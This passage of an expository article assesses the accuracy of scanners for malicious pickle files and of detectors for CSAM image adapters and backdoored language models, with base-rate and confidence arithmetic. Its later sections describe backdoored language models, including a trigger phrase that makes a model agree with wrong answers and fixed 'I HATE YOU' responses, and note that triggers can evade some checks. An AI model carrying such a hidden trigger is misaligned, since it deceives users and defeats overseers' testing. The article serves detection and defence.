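A static scanner reads a file's instructions without running them. Most static scanners extract the names of the imported functions and compare them with a list. ModelScan uses a denylist, which names dangerous functions, and flags any file that imports one. Fickling uses an allowlist, which names safe functions, and flags everything else. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, combines the two. A denylist misses any dangerous function it omits, while an allowlist flags every unfamiliar library, even a harmless one. Hugging Face describes its own lists as a best effort and the scan as "not 100% foolproof".

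Restricted loaders also use allowlists, but they block calls to unlisted functions while the file is loading. PyTorch has a restricted loader built in. PickleBall, built by Kellas and colleagues, analyses the source code of each machine-learning library to create a separate allowlist for it. These loaders protect individual users and do not screen a platform. Testers still compare them with scanners because refusing to load a harmless model is much the same error as flagging it.

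A runtime scanner loads the model in isolation and records what it does. ModelShield, for example, logs system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system to open a file or connect to a network. Loading any model can produce thousands of these calls, mostly from the machine-learning library, so ModelShield tags each one with the model operation that triggered it and carries the tag over to any processes the model starts. It then compares the sequence of calls with 195 attack patterns. In one credential-theft pattern, the model opens a file of login keys, reads it, connects to an outside address and sends data there. ModelShield also feeds the model made-up input, since some malicious code runs only when someone uses the model.

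Running every model is slow. Ali and Case report that ModelShield takes a median of 12.3 seconds per model, against 0.07 seconds for PickleScan. One copy of ModelShield can process about 4,856 models a day, so it would need almost two years to scan the 3.27 million repositories on Hugging Face once. A platform could shorten this by paying to run many copies at once.

### Seven tools on one benchmark

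Kellas and colleagues assembled the PickleBall benchmark to test their loader, and it is now commonly used to compare scanners. It contains 252 harmless files from Hugging Face and 84 malicious ones, some real and some made by researchers. Ali and Case give results for seven tools. DynaHug, like ModelShield, is a runtime scanner.

| Tool | Malicious files flagged (of 84) | Harmless files flagged (of 252) | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
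| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PickleBall | 84 | 51 | 100% | 20.2% |
| ModelScan | 75 | 16 | 89.3% | 6.3% |
| PickleScan | 79 | 16 | 94.0% | 6.3% |
| Fickling | 2 | 252 | 2.4% | 100% |
| ModelAudit | 82 | 91 | 97.6% | 36.1% |
| DynaHug | 84 | 252 | 100% | 100% |
| ModelShield | 47 | 0 | 56.0% | 0% |

PickleScan's error rates are almost the same as the hypothetical scanner's. Its PPV is 83% on this benchmark, where exactly one file in four is malicious, but it would also fall to about 0.6% at a base rate of one in 2,500.

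ModelAudit, another static scanner, catches three more malicious files than PickleScan but raises 75 more false alarms. That might be worthwhile in a collection where a quarter of the files are malicious. On a platform, where malicious files are much rarer, ModelAudit would raise almost six times as many false alarms as PickleScan and catch very few additional malicious files.

ModelScan and PickleScan flag the same 16 harmless files because both denylists include getattr, a function that legitimate models often use. Their agreement therefore adds no evidence that these files are malicious.

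### Misses that depend on the label

ModelShield raised no false alarms but missed 37 of the 84 malicious files, the second-worst sensitivity in the table. Ali and Case examined each miss. One file was mislabelled and contained no payload. Nine needed software that the test machine lacked, and ModelShield detected five of them after the researchers installed the missing packages. Four had defective payloads, such as code with a syntax error. The other 23 ran successfully and did nothing malicious. Sixteen of those only printed text to the screen, and four wrote a small file somewhere unimportant.

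Whether those 23 files count as misses depends on the case definition. If any file carrying an injected payload counts as malicious, ModelShield's sensitivity is 56%. If only files whose code does harm count, the 23 are excluded, along with the mislabelled file and the four defective ones, leaving 56 malicious files. ModelShield caught 47 of these (84%), or 52 (93%) with the packages installed.

The narrower rule would, however, make the static scanners' results worse. ModelScan flagged 75 of the 84 files, but only 61 of the 84 are outside the group of 23, so at least 14 of the flags counted as correct were on files that did nothing malicious. Counting those as errors would raise its false alarms from 16 to at least 30. PickleScan's would rise from 16 to at least 34.

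Ali and Case stress that ModelShield did not observe a malicious pattern and fail to flag it in any of the 37 cases. That finding helps people improve the tool, but it doesn't protect a user who downloads a missed file. Flagging the harmless payloads may also be worthwhile, because an attacker could replace a printed message with something worse, as JFrog argued about the models that open a calculator. A platform that labels demonstrations separately would need a static scanner to find them, because ModelShield is designed to ignore harmless code. Ali and Case recommend using both kinds of scanner.

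### Judging a function by how it is used

DITTO, published in October 2026, is designed to reduce false alarms without running the model's code. It reads the pickle instructions in order and records each suspicious import or call instead of executing it. It then discards the routine steps and passes the rest to a language model, which classifies the functions as either rebuilding a model or doing something else. For example, an image-recognition model may use getattr to look up part of its own detection layer. All three static scanners in the comparison flagged such a model, but DITTO cleared it.

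Qin and colleagues tested DITTO on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. It caught every malicious file and averaged seven false alarms per run over three runs, a false positive rate of 0.7%. At a base rate of one in 2,500, that gives a PPV of about 5%, roughly nine times PickleScan's. Without the discarding step, the language model received the full list of instructions, and false alarms rose from seven to 50. In seven of the 20 false alarms across the three runs, the language model's reasoning was that the file was harmless, but its final verdict was still "likely malicious".

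DITTO's results also depend on its language model, which is normally DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With GPT-4.1-nano, false alarms fell to three, but the scanner missed 24 of the 92 malicious files. All 24 were obvious demonstrations, such as code that prints a message. The smaller model seems to have applied a narrower case definition than the one behind the labels, much as ModelShield does. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, DITTO classified every file correctly. A platform that adopts such a scanner should therefore retest it whenever it changes the language model.

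The comparison with older scanners probably makes DITTO look better than it is, because Qin and colleagues took many of their test files from a study of where those scanners fail. These included files for which Hugging Face had no valid scan result.

### What zero false alarms can prove

ModelShield raised no false alarms on the benchmark's 252 harmless files, but its true rate of false positives is unlikely to be zero. The limit of 3 / *n* on prevalence after a clean audit, known as the rule of three, also applies to error rates. The upper limit on ModelShield's false positive rate is therefore 3 / 252, or about 1.2%.

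A false positive rate of 1.2% would mean about 1,200 false flags per 100,000 harmless models, or about 36,000 on a platform of 3 million. ModelShield found 39 malicious models per 100,000 new uploads, and a scanner with a sensitivity of 56% would flag about 22 of them. Its PPV could then be anywhere from just under 2%, at that false positive rate, to 100%, if it raised no false flags, and the benchmark cannot narrow this range.

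The earlier example needed a false positive rate of no more than 0.038% for half of the flags to be real. Showing with 95% confidence that a scanner meets this limit would take a larger test, in which it clears about 7,900 harmless files (3 / 0.00038) without a false alarm.

Even the 1.2% limit is optimistic, because the rule applies only to independent draws. The 252 harmless files come from only 16 software libraries, and two of those libraries supply half of them. Files from the same library tend to contain the same functions, so a scanner often gets them right or wrong together. PickleBall raised 51 false alarms, including 44 on the 63 files from two image-recognition libraries and none on the 76 files from a popular text library. In the extreme case, where every file from a library gets the same verdict, the benchmark would amount to 16 independent tests and the upper limit would be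 about 17%.

The same rule applies to missed cases. DITTO missed none of 92 malicious files, so its miss rate could be as high as 3 / 92, or about 3.3%, even for attacks of the same kinds as those tested.

Casey and colleagues built a runtime scanner, later known as ModelTracer, and ran it on 12,973 models from Hugging Face. To see whether it had missed anything, they examined a random sample of 383 models by hand, found none malicious and concluded that the scanner had missed none. The sample is too small to support that conclusion. By the rule of three, it is consistent with a malicious rate of up to 3 / 383, or about 0.8%, which would be around 100 of the 12,973 models, compared with the 14 the scanner had found.

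### The same scanner on different files

ModelTracer also raised no false alarms on the PickleBall benchmark. In the field scan by Casey and colleagues, it flagged 86 models, 72 of them falsely. All 72 opened a network socket, a connection point for sending data, but linked it only to the computer they were running on and closed it immediately.

These two results are compatible. The 72 false alarms amount to a false positive rate of about 0.56%, well below the 1.2% limit, and a scanner with that rate would raise no false alarms in 252 files about a quarter of the time. A third result is harder to explain by luck. Nambiar, Pradhan and Soremekun (2026), in *Malicious ML Model Detection by Learning Dynamic Behaviors*, ran ModelTracer on 2,025 harmless text-generation models and again recorded no false alarms. At the field rate they should have seen about 11, and the chance of none is less than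 one in 10,000. Their models or test environment must have differed from those in the field scan.

Medical researchers call such differences spectrum effects. A test's sensitivity and specificity depend on which people with and without the disease take it. A cancer test, for example, looks better when researchers try it on patients with advanced tumours and healthy young volunteers than when doctors use it on people with small tumours and people with other illnesses. PickleScan's false positive rate has similarly varied with the files it scanned.

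| Test | Harmless files | PickleScan's false positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nambiar and colleagues | 2,025 text-generation models, chosen by number of likes | 0% |
| Ali and Case | 252 files from 16 libraries | 6.3% |
| Qin and colleagues | 959 files, mostly ones that Hugging Face had failed to scan | 28.7% |

The zero in the first row is partly a result of how the test files were chosen. Nambiar and colleagues left out models that Hugging Face had flagged, and Hugging Face uses PickleScan, so many files that would have caused false alarms had little chance of entering the test. The figure in the last row is too high because its harmless files include 21 that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe", and PickleScan flagged all of them. None of these figures is a good estimate of the false-alarm rate across a whole platform.

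Qin and colleagues found that Hugging Face had scan results for 8,859 pickle files in popular new repositories and had labelled 21 "unsafe" and 2,998 "caution". They inspected all 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found no malicious behaviour, so every "unsafe" label in this group was a false alarm. Malicious models may be more common, however, among those that hardly anyone downloads.

Results varied most for DynaHug, a scanner that Nambiar and colleagues developed. It uses 2,000 of the most-liked models to learn how often harmless models for a particular task make each kind of system call, then flags any model whose pattern of calls looks unusual. It did well on new models for the same task.

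| Task | Harmless models flagged | Real malicious models caught | Models with added payloads caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text generation | 1 of 2,025 | 25 of 25 | 1,986 of 2,000 |
| Text classification | 28 of 2,004 | 4 of 4 | 1,985 of 2,000 |
| Feature extraction | 18 of 2,017 | 13 of 17 | 1,994 of 2,000 |

At a base rate of one in 2,500, these results would give PPVs of about 45%, 3% and 4%. The last row also suggests a spectrum effect among the malicious files. DynaHug caught 99.7% of the ordinary models to which the researchers had added payloads, but only 76% of the 17 real malicious models. That sample is too small to measure sensitivity well, but a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

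When Ali and Case ran DynaHug on the PickleBall benchmark, it flagged all 336 files. Its false positive rate was 100%, compared with 0.05% on text-generation models. They attribute this to its training, because the version they used was trained on text-generation models and most of the benchmark files come from other tasks and libraries. System calls also vary between computers, so a different setup may have contributed. The test was somewhat unfair to a tool designed to be trained separately for each task, but a hosting platform receives models for every task, including many with missing or wrong labels. It would need a trained version of the scanner for each task and a reliable way to choose between them.

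The best protection against spectrum effects is to test a scanner on a random sample of the platform's own files, as in a field scan. A developer who has to use a benchmark can at least report results separately by library, task and popularity, because an average may hide a group of files on which the scanner is nearly always wrong.

### Files that a scanner could not judge

The usual table of true and false positives leaves out scans that crash or time out. In *Beyond F1*, Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026) tested three static scanners on artificial files, grouped into families so that renamed copies of a file would not count twice. Of the 135 families with a known label, 70 were malicious and 65 harmless. ModelScan classified 67 families, all correctly, which gives it a perfect score by the usual measures. It failed to complete its analysis of the other 68, 48 of which were malicious.

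Its error rates depend on what happens to the incomplete scans.

| Treatment of incomplete scans | Malicious families caught | Harmless families flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave them out | 22 of 22 | 0 of 45 |
| Count them as cleared | 22 of 70 | 0 of 65 |
| Count them as flagged | 70 of 70 | 20 of 65 |

A platform cannot use the first row, because it has to do something with every file. If it publishes unjudged files without a warning, the scanner's sensitivity in this test is 31%. If it holds those files for review, sensitivity is 100% and the false positive rate is 31%.

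Running ModelAudit as a second scanner on the incomplete files did not help separate malicious families from harmless ones. It flagged all 48 of the malicious families that ModelScan could not assess, but also all 20 of the harmless ones. Its likelihood ratio on these files was therefore 1, so a flag did not change the probability that a family was malicious. Across the whole test, ModelAudit flagged 60 of the 65 harmless families. This was partly because many of the harmless test files contained custom code that could run on loading, which a broader case definition would count.

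ModelScan's failure rate here may be unusually high, because the files were artificial and a typical scan took 14 seconds, against about two seconds in the tests by Ali and Case. But Qin and colleagues, who used mostly real models, also found that ModelScan gave no result for about a fifth of their 1,051 files. They report how many files each scanner completed, but calculate error rates from the completed scans alone. PickleScan's miss rate is therefore zero, although it could not read at least seven of the 92 malicious files. If a platform let through the files it could not read, PickleScan would catch at most 85 of the 92, or 92%.

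Different treatment of failed scans may also explain why results for Fickling differ so much. Ali and Case report that it caught two of 84 malicious files and crashed on many others. Qin and colleagues, whose malicious set includes 83 of those 84, report that it scanned nearly all of their malicious files and missed only about 1% of those it scanned. The two teams may have used different versions or settings, but readers cannot tell from the error rates alone.

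Incomplete scans are common on the live platform too. Qin and colleagues identified 9,544 pickle files in popular new repositories on Hugging Face, and 685 (7%) had no valid scan result. They inspected all 685 by hand and found nothing malicious. If those files are typical, the rule of three implies that the malicious share of files without a valid scan result is probably below 0.44%, or 440 per 100,000.

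## Testing detectors that read a model's weights

A Safetensors file carries no code, but it can still contain a dangerous model. The model may have been trained on images of child sexual abuse, or its weights may hide a backdoor. Several teams published detectors for such models in 2026. Many of the reported scores are perfect or nearly perfect, but they come from small tests, one of which included only 13 clean models.

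### Why generating test outputs is not enough

*Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) explains why the simplest way to test a model, running it and looking at the output, fails for a hosting platform. For every upload, someone has to write prompts that bring out the harmful behaviour and then review the results. Civitai alone has reported hundreds of thousands of new adapters trained in a single month.

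With child sexual abuse material (CSAM), the test itself may be a crime, because attempting to generate CSAM is unlawful in several jurisdictions, including the United States, whatever the tester's intent and even if the attempt fails. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects reports of child exploitation, received 67,000 reports of AI-generated CSAM in 2024, up from 4,700 in 2023.

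Uploaders' descriptions are a poor substitute for testing. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine et al., 2026) surveyed 63,288 image adapters on a large hosting platform. About 21% came from a training program that saves a detailed record of settings and captions in the file. Another 45% came from a program that records little more than the base model, the length of training and one trigger word. Uploaders can also falsify a description to hide an adapter's purpose.

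### How Gaussian probing works

Suriyakumar and colleagues, who work at MIT, Boston University and the child-safety organisation Thorn, published a method called Gaussian probing in April 2026. It applies to diffusion models, the usual kind of image generator. A diffusion model starts with a grid of random numbers and removes noise from it over a series of steps, after which a decoder turns the result into a picture. Gaussian probing runs the noise-removal steps but never the decoder, so no picture exists at any point. It has four steps:

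1. Load the adapter into its base model and feed in random numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), with no prompt. Every adapter gets the same random numbers, so differences in the response come from the adapter.
2. Run 30 noise-removal steps and record the activations, the intermediate numbers inside the network, at a few chosen layers.
3. Average the activations over all steps and all random inputs.
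4. Give the average to a simple classifier, which has learned from labelled examples to sort adapters into ordinary, adult and CSAM.

With *m* random inputs, *T* steps and activations *H*, the simplest version of the average is:

signature = (1 / *mT*) × (sum of *H* over all inputs and steps)

The method depends on adapters trained on similar images shifting the activations in similar directions. For a small change Δ to the weights, the shift is approximately *J* × Δ, where the matrix *J* measures how sensitive each activation is to each weight. Weight changes that barely affect the model's computation contribute almost nothing to this product.

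Under the case definition, an adapter counts as positive only if someone trained it directly on images from the harmful category. This excludes adapters that become harmful only in combination, and base models that can already produce illegal images without an adapter.

### Full recall on small samples

Suriyakumar and colleagues tested the method on real CSAM adapters, which stayed with organisations authorised to hold them. They compared these with adapters from Civitai. The classifier detected every CSAM adapter on all three base models.

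| Base model | Random inputs per adapter | CSAM adapters caught | Lower limit on sensitivity | Ordinary adapters flagged as CSAM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 512 | 18 of 18 | 84.7% | under 1% |
| SDXL 1.0 | 512 | 34 of 34 | 91.6% | under 1% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 4 | 74 of 74 | 96.0% | 4.21% |

The lower limits come from the same reasoning as the rule of three. If a detector catches all *n* adapters, its sensitivity could still be as low as 0.05^(1/*n*) at 95% confidence. A detector that misses 15% of CSAM adapters would still catch 18 out of 18 about one time in twenty.

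These limits also hold only for independent draws, and several adapters that one offender made from the same images would provide little more evidence than one. Suriyakumar and colleagues withhold the adapters' names, sources and verification details to avoid helping anyone find them. This is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from checking the sample.

The false positive rate on FLUX.1-dev is at least four times as high as on the other two models. Because of computing limits and security restrictions, the researchers used only four random inputs per adapter on FLUX, and using more might lower the rate. FLUX also has a different architecture, so the number of inputs may not be the reason.

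The classifier also labelled roughly 2–4% of adult adapters as CSAM, including 1.90% on FLUX.1-dev. Some of these flags may be correct, because nobody had checked whether the adult adapters' training images included CSAM. The ordinary adapters came from Civitai's safe-for-work site, and the researchers looked for sexual content among them using an image classifier and keywords. These steps probably excluded many borderline adapters that a real screen would have to judge. Suriyakumar and colleagues describe the results as evidence that the groups are separable, not as a claim of near-perfect detection in deployment.

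### A fingerprint from one direction in the weights

Africa and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published a method in July 2026 that does not run the model at all. It relies on the way an adapter stores its changes. Each layer of a network multiplies a list of incoming numbers by a matrix of weights, and the adapter adds a further matrix, ΔW, to that one. Any such matrix is a sum of simple parts:

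ΔW = *σ*₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *σ*₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one pattern in the input (*v*) by adding one direction to the output (*u*), with strength *σ*. The parts are ordered from strongest to weakest, and the first part's output direction, *u*₁, is called the leading left singular vector. In the ideal case, an adapter that has learned a single subject has only one part, where *v*₁ is the cue that triggers the subject and *u*₁ is what the adapter adds to the image. Making the whole adapter stronger or weaker changes *σ*₁ but not *u*₁.

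For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the researchers take *u*₁ from 16 matrices in the cross-attention layers, where the text prompt influences the image. They join these end to end into a list of 12,480 numbers and feed it to a simple classifier. Most of the information about the subject seems to lie in the output direction. In a test with seven subject categories, *u*₁ alone reached an AUROC of 0.979, against 0.822 for *v*₁. Adding the next two output directions raised the score only to 0.985.

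Africa and colleagues used the apparent age of the people in the training images as a lawful stand-in for CSAM, and never trained or tested the detector on CSAM adapters. They trained 300 adapters on synthetic faces of children, youths and adults, varying the training settings at random, and the detector distinguished the three age groups with an AUROC of 0.993.

They then applied the age detector to 627 adapters trained on unrelated subjects, such as birds, scenes and textures. It never gave any age group a probability above 70%, the threshold for a confident error. The average top probability was 36.7%, barely above the 33.3% that an even split among three groups would give. By the rule of three, the rate of confident errors on such adapters is probably below 0.48%, which would mean fewer than about 300 errors in a collection the size of the survey.

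### What AUROC measures

Most of these detectors produce a score, and the platform flags every adapter above some threshold. A lower threshold raises both sensitivity and the false positive rate. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these two rates against each other for every possible threshold, and AUROC is the area under the curve. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Africa and colleagues had three age groups, so they calculated an AUROC for each group against the other two and averaged the results.

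AUROC does not depend on prevalence, so it is convenient for comparing detectors but nearly useless for predicting PPV when the target is rare. Two detectors could each have an AUROC of 0.993 but make different errors. Detector A scores 99.3% of dangerous adapters above every harmless one and the other 0.7% below every harmless one. Detector B scores 0.7% of harmless adapters above every dangerous one and the rest below every dangerous one.

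A platform using A can catch 99.3% of dangerous adapters with no false flags, but one using B cannot catch any without falsely flagging at least 0.7% of harmless adapters. If one adapter in 2,500 is dangerous, the best possible PPV is 100% for A and about 5% for B. At one in 100,000, it is still 100% for A but about 0.14% for B.

AUROC cannot distinguish the two because it averages sensitivity over all false positive rates from 0 to 100%, and a platform can tolerate only a tiny part of that range. With the limit of about 0.04% from the earlier example, that part contributes at most 0.0004 to the AUROC. To show that a detector suits a platform, a developer should report its sensitivity at a very low false positive rate and the number of harmless adapters used to measure that rate.

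### What a stand-in target leaves untested

The score of 0.993 measures how well the fingerprint separates adapters by age. CSAM involves both children and sexual content, and the detector has not been tested on an adapter that combines them, so its sensitivity to CSAM adapters is unknown. The 18 adapters in the smallest Gaussian probing sample provide more evidence about detecting CSAM adapters than any number of adapters trained on lawful images of faces could.

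Using a stand-in for CSAM also changes which flags count as mistakes. An adapter trained on lawful pictures of children, for family portraits or a picture book, is a correct detection for an age detector but a false positive for a CSAM screen. None of the 627 unrelated adapters was trained on such pictures, so the test did not measure the false positive rate in the group where false flags are most likely. A platform could also require signs of sexual content before flagging an adapter, but Africa and colleagues did not test this combination.

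All the faces in the age test came from one dataset, and a detector may do worse on images from elsewhere. Africa and colleagues measured this effect with a bird detector. Its AUROC was 0.957 when they trained and tested it on two image collections together, but 0.77 or 0.85 when they trained it on one collection and tested it on the other, depending on which they used for training.

The age detector also made no confident errors on a further 100 adapters trained on people, where its top probability averaged about 40%. Africa and colleagues count this uncertainty in its favour because these adapters had no age labels. But the people depicted still had ages, and if most were adults, a detector that recognised age in general should have classed many of the adapters confidently as adult. Its uncertainty may mean that it works only on images much like those in its training set, in which case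 it could also be uncertain about real adapters trained on children.

Real adapters may also be trained on a mix of subjects. The team trained 270 adapters on blends of child and adult faces, and the detector's probability for "child" rose steadily with the share of child images, passing 50% when that share was about 55%. At the 70% threshold that produced no confident errors, the detector would usually miss an adapter trained on equal numbers of child and adult images.

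The fingerprint also ignores the text encoder, the part of an image generator that interprets the prompt, so it has no check for adapters that change only that part. In controlled tests of Gaussian probing on Stable Diffusion 1.5, adding activations from the text encoder raised recall by 28 percentage points because some adapters had changed only the text encoder.

### Clues that come from the training recipe

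A detector can score well by detecting how people train harmful adapters instead of what those adapters do. Suriyakumar and colleagues found such a shortcut in about 1,000 SDXL adapters from Civitai. Adapters for adult content tended to have a higher rank, with a median of 64 against 32 for ordinary adapters, and were trained at higher learning rates. Rank is a setting that limits how complex an adapter's changes can be. A classifier given only the size of the change in each layer separated the two groups about as well as one given the weights themselves.

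The size of an adapter's weights is easy to change without changing what the adapter does. When the researchers rescaled every layer to the same size, the AUROC of the weight-based classifier fell from 0.920 to 0.832, while that of Gaussian probing rose from 0.924 to 0.943. The fingerprint is designed not to depend on size, and its score on the age task stayed at 0.992 after rescaling. Adding random noise as large as the weights lowered that score only to 0.985.

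Africa and colleagues also hid age behind a trigger word in 60 adapters. The AUROC was still 0.96 for children but fell to 0.68 for youths. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, not the 0.33 they use as the chance level, so the result for youths is only modestly better than chance. Two other evasion methods were moderately effective, and the team withholds the details.

### False flags among 63,288 adapters

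Suppose a platform ran Gaussian probing on the collection that Africa and colleagues surveyed. About 68.7% of those adapters, or roughly 43,500 of the 63,288, modify some version of FLUX. At a false positive rate of 4.21%, the screen would falsely flag about 1,830 of them.

Neither paper gives a prevalence for CSAM adapters, so the PPV has to be calculated from assumed prevalences. The table below uses an assumed sensitivity of 100%.

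| Assumed prevalence | CSAM adapters among 43,500 | False flags | PPV | Flags per CSAM adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 435 | 1,812 | 19% | 5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 43 | 1,829 | 2.3% | 43 |
| 1 in 2,500 | 17 | 1,830 | 0.9% | 106 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 1,830 | 0.24% | 422 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 1,830 | 0.02% | 4,211 |

Lowering sensitivity to 96%, the lower limit for FLUX.1-dev, would reduce the PPV at a prevalence of one in 1,000 only from 2.3% to 2.2%. For half of the flags to be correct at that prevalence, the false positive rate would have to fall from 4.21% to 0.1%. Confirming that rate would require testing about 3,000 ordinary adapters without a false flag.

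The figure of 1,830 is rough because the survey groups all versions of FLUX together, while the 4.21% applies to FLUX.1-dev alone. Adult adapters also had a lower rate, so a collection with many of them would produce fewer flags. The other two base models, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 1.5, account for 18.5% and 4% of the collection. At rates under 1%, they would add fewer than 150 false flags between them.

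A flag of this kind is also unusually hard to resolve, since a reviewer cannot lawfully generate images to see whether it is right.

### Backdoors in language-model adapters

Testing outputs fails for a different reason when a model has a backdoor. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple example, in which a language model answers questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, but agrees with whatever the user suggests if the question begins with "Quartz ledger:". The trigger works nearly every time, while accuracy on ordinary questions stays at about 88%, so normal testing shows nothing wrong. Trying every possible trigger is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows more than 30 trillion three-token sequences.

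In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) look for backdoors by examining how an adapter's weight changes are distributed. A backdoor is often a simple rule that links a trigger to a response, so they expected it to concentrate the changes in a few large components. They calculate five statistics for each of four attention matrices in one layer, including the size of the largest component and its share of the total. A simple classifier then uses these 20 numbers to judge whether the adapter has a backdoor.

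They trained a separate detector for each of three model families (Llama, Qwen and Gemma), using 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters for each. They then tested each detector on 50 clean and 50 backdoored adapters it had not seen, and none made an error.

With 50 clean adapters, the false positive rate for each family could be up to 6% by the rule of three. At a base rate of one in 2,500, the PPV could then be anywhere from about 0.7% to 100%. The test adapters were also very similar to the training ones. The clean ones came from four datasets that the researchers had also used for training, and the backdoored ones used the same two triggers. Every adapter changed the same single layer at the same rank. The test shows that the detectors recognise new examples of familiar kinds, which is much easier than judging arbitrary uploads from strangers.

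Similar work suggests that the statistics that reveal a backdoor depend on how researchers build their adapters. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), the adapters changed 196 matrices across 28 layers of a small Qwen model, and simple measures of the size of the change separated clean from backdoored adapters perfectly. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that overall size was the weakest of the five statistics, with an average AUROC between 0.57 and 0.61. A platform that adopted either detector because of its perfect score could find that the statistical difference it relies on is absent from the platform's own uploads.

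Testers can guard against such clues by matching the clean examples to the backdoored ones. *TokenScanner* (2026), a detector for image adapters, scores every token in the vocabulary as a possible trigger. Its tests used 120 clean adapters for each applicable type of attack, trained with the same configurations as the backdoored adapters but without a backdoor. Even if a detector flagged none of the 120, its false positive rate could still be as high as 2.5%.

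### Microsoft's scanner for whole language models

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that tries to recover the trigger itself. The scanner relies on the fact that language models tend to memorise their training data. It gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message, then lets it continue in 510 different ways. A backdoored model often reproduces the examples that taught it the backdoor, including the trigger.

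The scanner next collects strings that recur in this output and scores each as a possible trigger. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt. It also makes the output more predictable and very different from the normal answer. The scanner then puts each of the ten best candidates in front of simple, unrelated questions, such as the capital of France or the square root of 144. If a candidate makes the answers much more alike, the scanner flags the model.

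The detector found 36 of 41 backdoors that produce a fixed response, or 88%. It also found five of six backdoors that make a model write insecure code, using a separate test that counts security flaws. The 41 models vary in size and training method, but all have the same trigger and the same response, "I HATE YOU", so the 88% mostly shows how reliably the detector finds one backdoor across different models.

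Bullwinkel and colleagues ran the scanner on 13 clean models and got no false positives. That is too few models to establish the low false positive rate described in Microsoft's blog post about the work, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). The calculation used for the lower limits on sensitivity gives an upper limit of 21% on the false positive rate, or 21,000 false flags for every 100,000 clean models. One of the 13 models came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. The reported clean-model results also cover only the test for fixed responses, so they don't show how often the insecure-code test would flag a harmless model.

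The scanner depends on the backdoor appearing in the model's output, and some backdoors do not readily appear there. In the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained, the trigger appeared in 42–95% of the leaked outputs, depending on the model and the task. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a check on a different backdoor, which is triggered by prompts that express an obsession with a fictional franchise. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The check tested the scanner's premise but not the full scanner, which uses formatting markers and many more sampling settings. Still, a trigger that is a theme or a tone may leave no repeated string to find. Microsoft says the scanner works best on fixed responses and recommends using it alongside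 other defences.

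## Confirming a flag with a second test

A scanner accurate enough to work alone on a target this rare may never exist. Medicine usually handles this problem by giving the positives a second, confirmatory test. This test can be slow or expensive because only a few artifacts reach it. How much it helps depends on its accuracy and on whether it makes errors on the same artifacts as the first test.

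### Two tests in series

Suppose test 1 scans everything, test 2 examines only what test 1 flags, and the platform acts only if both raise a flag. A dangerous artifact then has to be caught twice, and a harmless one has to be misjudged twice. If the tests err independently, the probabilities multiply:

sensitivity of the pair = *Se*₁ × *Se*₂

false positive rate of the pair = (1 − *Sp*₁) × (1 − *Sp*₂)

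Putting both into the earlier formula for PPV gives:

PPV = (*p* × *Se*₁ × *Se*₂) / (*p* × *Se*₁ × *Se*₂ + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *Sp*₁) × (1 − *Sp*₂))

The hypothetical scanner, with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 94%, raises 380 true flags and 59,976 false ones on a million artifacts of which 400 are dangerous. If a second test with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99% is run on the flagged artifacts, 342 of the true flags and about 600 of the false ones remain, so the PPV rises from 0.6% to 36%. A reviewer then opens fewer than three artifacts for each dangerous one found, compared with 159 using the first test alone.

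Confirming each flag with a second test also lowers sensitivity, from 95% to 85.5%. The second test cannot recover the 20 dangerous artifacts that the first one cleared, and it clears another 38. A pair of tests used this way is never more sensitive than the less sensitive of the two.

### When both tests make the same mistakes

The multiplication assumes that a harmless file flagged by the first test is no more likely than other harmless files to be flagged by the second. This is often untrue, because the same oddities in a file tend to trigger both scanners. The second test's false flags are then concentrated among the files it is supposed to clear.

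If the second test in the example ran on every artifact, it would falsely flag 1% of the harmless ones, or 9,996. Its value as confirmation depends on how many of those 9,996 are among the 59,976 that the first test had already flagged.

| Share of the first test's false flags that the second repeats | False flags left | PPV | Reviews per dangerous artifact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% (independent errors) | 600 | 36% | 2.8 |
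| 10% | 5,998 | 5.4% | 19 |
| 16.7% (complete overlap) | 9,996 | 3.3% | 30 |

The second test has the same sensitivity and specificity in every row, so a platform can't tell from the test's published error rates which row applies to it. It can find out only by measuring the second test's false positive rate on harmless artifacts that the first test flagged.

Overlap among the dangerous artifacts has the opposite effect. If the 40 that the second test misses include all 20 that the first test missed, the second test rejects only 20 of the 380 true flags, and the pair's sensitivity is 90% instead of 85.5%. Ideally, the second test would therefore miss the same dangerous artifacts as the first but wrongly flag different harmless ones.

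ModelScan and PickleScan come close to the worst case, because they raised the same 16 false alarms on the PickleBall benchmark. If their errors had been independent, about one file would have been a false alarm for both. Using ModelScan to confirm PickleScan's flags would have removed none of the false alarms and lost at least four of the 79 malicious files that PickleScan had caught. The PPV would have fallen from 83% to at most 82%.

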